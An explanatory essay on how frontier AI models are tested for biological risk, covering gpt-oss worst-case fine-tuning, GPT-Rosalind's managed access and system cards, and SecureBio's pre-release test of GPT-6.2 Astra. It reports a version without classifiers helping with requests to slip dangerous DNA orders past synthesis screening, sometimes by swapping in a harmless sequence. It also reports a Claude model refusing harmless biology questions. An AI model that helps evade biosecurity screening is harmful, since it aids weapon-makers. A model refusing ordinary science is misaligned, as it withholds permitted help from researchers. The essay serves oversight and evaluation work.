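OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, under a licence that allows almost any use. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so testing gpt-oss only as released would have revealed little about how dangerous it could become. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers therefore estimated how capable a hostile expert could make the model in biology and cybersecurity.

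The worst-case version performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released that April and rated below "High" in both fields on its own scale of dangerous abilities. In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

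According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, three outside parties reviewed the method before the release: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The reviewers worked from a draft paper and some unpublished details, so they could criticise the method but did not repeat the measurements.

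The comparison with o3 may understate the risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI could watch for misuse of o3 on its own service, while nobody monitors a downloaded model. An attacker could therefore find gpt-oss more useful than a slightly better model behind a filter. OpenAI can reply that o3 fell short of the High threshold even without its filters, but OpenAI uses the same scale for models it can monitor and withdraw. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set their thresholds more conservatively, because most safeguards that work after release are no longer available to them. They add that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. OpenAI did allow for some of the difference by testing a hostile version of gpt-oss.

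The comparison also depends on how well OpenAI reported its tests of o3. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the STREAM reporting standard to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about the chemical and biological tests of o3 and two rival models. The companies' reports were among the most detailed of their time, but each contained useful details that the others left out.

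The worst-case estimate can also go out of date. It reflects the skill and tools its makers had in the summer of 2025, but the weights will stay available to people with better tools. The release at least lets outsiders make a new estimate without asking OpenAI, though they might have to withhold details of their methods, as the auditors of Evo 2 did.

### What later open-weight models have changed

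Stronger open-weight models have made one part of OpenAI's conclusion better supported. Someone who wants help with biology from an open-weight model now has little reason to choose gpt-oss, so removing it would achieve little even if that were possible. The larger version of gpt-oss is still fairly easy to run, though, because it fits on a single data-centre chip. By contrast, Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of their misuse among well-resourced groups.

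The 2025 conclusion is a poor guide to what developers can safely release now. OpenAI could describe gpt-oss as weaker than o3, which was itself below High. The frontier has since moved past o3. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the current frontier. An open-weight model that matched the closed models of 2026 could not pass the test that gpt-oss passed.

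It might still pass the comparison with existing open-weight models. If each new open-weight model scored three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal, yet the score would rise by 30 points after ten releases. The comparison fairly measures what one release adds, but a developer also needs a limit that stays fixed when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

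### Who may use GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April. Scientists can use it to search the literature, analyse data and work with specialised biological software and databases.

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind as a research preview to selected organisations. In an update of 11 September, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced access for eligible organisations worldwide. A month later, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. OpenAI also sponsors developers of defences against biological threats, and one of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to screen orders for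 synthetic DNA. Government users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments for new biological threats.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes how the company chose customers for that version. Applicants had to show a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of their research and the ability to control who used their accounts. OpenAI also checked that companies and other non-government applicants were genuine. Approved customers had to limit access to staff who needed it and guard against misuse by insiders.

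Safety depended heavily on these checks. OpenAI had trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general model, GPT-5.5, might refuse, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was still meant to refuse requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses automatic monitors on its widely available models to block unsafe answers as they are produced, but it did not do so for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It looked for signs of misuse and could restrict or end a customer's access. This is a form of the managed access that Carter and Butchello recommend for riskier biological models.

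### What the system card discloses

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* on 30 October 2026. It covers the model's usefulness in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, followed by eight tests of abilities that could be dangerous. Four of these, which OpenAI also used for the June version, measure laboratory troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to biological threats. The four new tests include one on predicting whether altered virus shells can still package DNA, a task that matters for gene therapy, and one on how coronaviruses enter human cells. The addendum also has sections on cybersecurity, AI improving itself, and safeguards.

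Readers can learn a lot from a document like the June card. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. On a test of real laboratory procedures, the model scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The card also gives a level of concern for some tests. In one, the model had to identify the only protein in a group of five that would attach to a target. Guessing would score 20%, and OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern. Publishing a threshold makes it harder for a company to explain away a high score later.

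OpenAI has not published GPT-Rosalind's weights or training data. In the June card, it describes the data only as additional material related to beneficial work in the life sciences, and says it did not specifically train the model on virology or the creation of biological threats. Outsiders can search Evo 2's training set to see which viruses Arc left out, but they cannot check OpenAI's statement against GPT-Rosalind's training data.

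Several of the test sets are also private. The laboratory test uses proprietary data, and OpenAI has never published the questions on biological threats that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and avoids spreading dangerous material, but it also prevents outsiders from recomputing the scores, even with full access to the model.

According to the June card, industry experts helped design and run some of the tests of usefulness, and SecureBio supplied virology questions that it had kept private. The card reports no independent assessment of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 itself. An outsider who wanted to conduct one would have to become a customer, and OpenAI would decide whether auditing its model counted as a credible use. University laboratories with sponsored access could already look for many ordinary faults, such as invented references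 or misread genomic data, but they would learn less about why the faults occurred.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gives some testers versions of its models that no customer receives. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the company's latest flagship model. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

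GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers also screen its use and can block a request even if the model would have answered. SecureBio tested versions with both layers, a version with the classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version with neither layer.

In one of its tests, an agent receives a request to help a dangerous order get past the checks that DNA synthesis companies run. The table shows how often each version refused.

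| Version | Protection in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three production versions | Classifiers and the model's own refusals | 100% |
| First test version without classifiers | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Updated test version without classifiers | The model's own refusals, after OpenAI's fix | 100% |
| Railfree version | None | 0% |

The result in the second row was surprising because earlier models tested without classifiers, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk, but warns that a user could apply the same help to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused every request.

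The production versions refused throughout, so their users were never exposed to this gap. It still mattered because, as SecureBio notes, an attacker might get around the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had already gone to customers without automatic blocking, so the model's own refusals had to stop a dangerous request at the moment someone made it.

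A black-box auditor could not have made this finding, because the production versions refused 100% of the requests both before and after the fix. If OpenAI had published the weights, outsiders could have found the weakness, because a downloaded model comes without the company's classifiers. But by then everyone who had downloaded the model would have had the weakness too. Giving a few testers access was enough to find the weakness and, unlike the audits of Evo 2, happened early enough for the developer to change the model before release.

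The fix has had only limited testing. The 100% figure comes from the same benchmark that exposed the problem, so by itself it doesn't show that the model would refuse similar requests in a different form. SecureBio also used other tests, including manual questioning by virologists, but it had only a week to test the updated version before its final report.

SecureBio's other results suggest that the model was not a large step up in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, it scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Human experts scored 21.6%. The model improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on two others, one of them on molecular biology. These scores leave out refused questions, so a model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 36 right scores 60%, not 36%. This is the right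 measure of what the model knows, but it overstates how much the model would help an ordinary user.

### How independent invited testers are

OpenAI decides which organisations to invite, which versions to give them and when. SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI only suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities. SecureBio also publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, which build on AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum. The full report on GPT-6.2 Astra compares the assessment with that standard.

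Such rules protect a test once it has begun, but they can't guarantee that a critical tester will be invited back. Nothing in the published findings suggests that this risk made SecureBio cautious, since it gave the most prominence to a fault in OpenAI's model. However, OpenAI had fixed the fault before it became public. A report on a serious weakness that the company had refused to fix would be a stronger sign of independence.

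Only 15 working days passed between first access and the final report, compared with the 20 in the EU's code of practice. This was still more time than in April 2026, when SecureBio had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days. The early warning on 30 October gave OpenAI time to respond, but if the final report had included a new problem, OpenAI would have had four days, including a weekend, to fix the model or postpone the launch.

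SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release, with a full technical report on its methods and results. Evaluators usually have to negotiate what they may publish, and readers can't tell from the finished report whether the parties agreed to leave out a result. Publishing the terms of access with each assessment would help.

Readers also can't repeat the tests, because they don't have access to the versions without safeguards. Withholding a version that refuses nothing is sensible, but it means readers have to rely on SecureBio for the finding.

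The testers could run the different versions to show that the model had stopped refusing, but they could not tell what in its training had caused the change. For that, they would have needed the training criteria and a record of what OpenAI had altered since GPT-6 Astra. They would also have had to take OpenAI's word that the model it released on 17 November was the one they had tested. A signed record like the one Peng and Nair propose for power-grid models could help them check this.

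### Access that does not depend on an invitation

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's practices as well as its models, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors test particular systems for a limited time, which is close to what SecureBio did. Higher levels require more access to internal information and cover more of the company. At the highest level, checking is continuous and has to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They see the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

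With deeper access, auditors could have answered questions about GPT-6.2 Astra that testing left open. They could have asked OpenAI's staff whether the company's own tests had already caught the missing refusals, and looked for the training change that removed them. If one change had weakened refusals about DNA orders, it might also have weakened other refusals that SecureBio had no test for.

A company has reasonable objections to all this. Each person who can see its training methods could leak them to competitors, and a version of the model without safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Few organisations have both the biological expertise and the security to handle such a model. These are good reasons to vet auditors and have them work on the company's own systems, but weaker reasons to let the company choose them, because a regulator or another independent body could approve qualified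 organisations and assign one to each model.

Guaranteed access for a few professional auditors would still leave out people like Juelsholt, who had no contract with Microsoft. To protect such people, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Outsiders could then test a public product without an invitation. But they would not get a version with its classifiers off, so they would still have missed the fault that SecureBio found.

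### When models refuse ordinary biology

Safeguards can also block scientists' harmless questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, reports that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models refused to explain what a k-mer is, a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length that is basic to genome analysis, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Such safeguards make scientists' work harder without reliably protecting anyone.

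In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick gave one question to two Claude models and four leading open-weight models, all from Chinese companies. The question was about a method of preparing patients' samples so that laboratories can find microbial DNA in them. A soap-like plant compound breaks open the human cells, and an enzyme then destroys the human DNA. The models had to search the literature and explain how the compound works and why it works best in very salty liquid. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, wrote the question and graded the answers.

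Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered and scored 75%, at a cost of $2.15. Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at maximum effort, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. At the lower setting the researchers used for Claude, the open-weight models scored between 60 and 75%, no better than Opus 5. All the answers were factually accurate and differed mainly in how well the models handled conflicting evidence.

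The experiment shows that a scientist whose question is refused can get a good answer from an open-weight model for a few cents. If the scientist runs that model locally, no company will see later questions. Strict refusals on harmless subjects may therefore push some biologists towards models that nobody monitors. But the experiment used one question and one grader, so it can't show how often models refuse legitimate work or which model is best at biology. It also concerns Anthropic's safeguards, which may be stricter or looser than OpenAI's. It doesn't show that the same models would help with a dangerous request, so it isn't an argument for dropping refusals altogether.

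GPT-Rosalind reduces this problem for scientists whose institutions can pass OpenAI's checks. A biologist at a new company or a small hospital may lack the required oversight and security, and would then have to use a general model or an open-weight one. Outside testers can help by measuring needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark records whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones.
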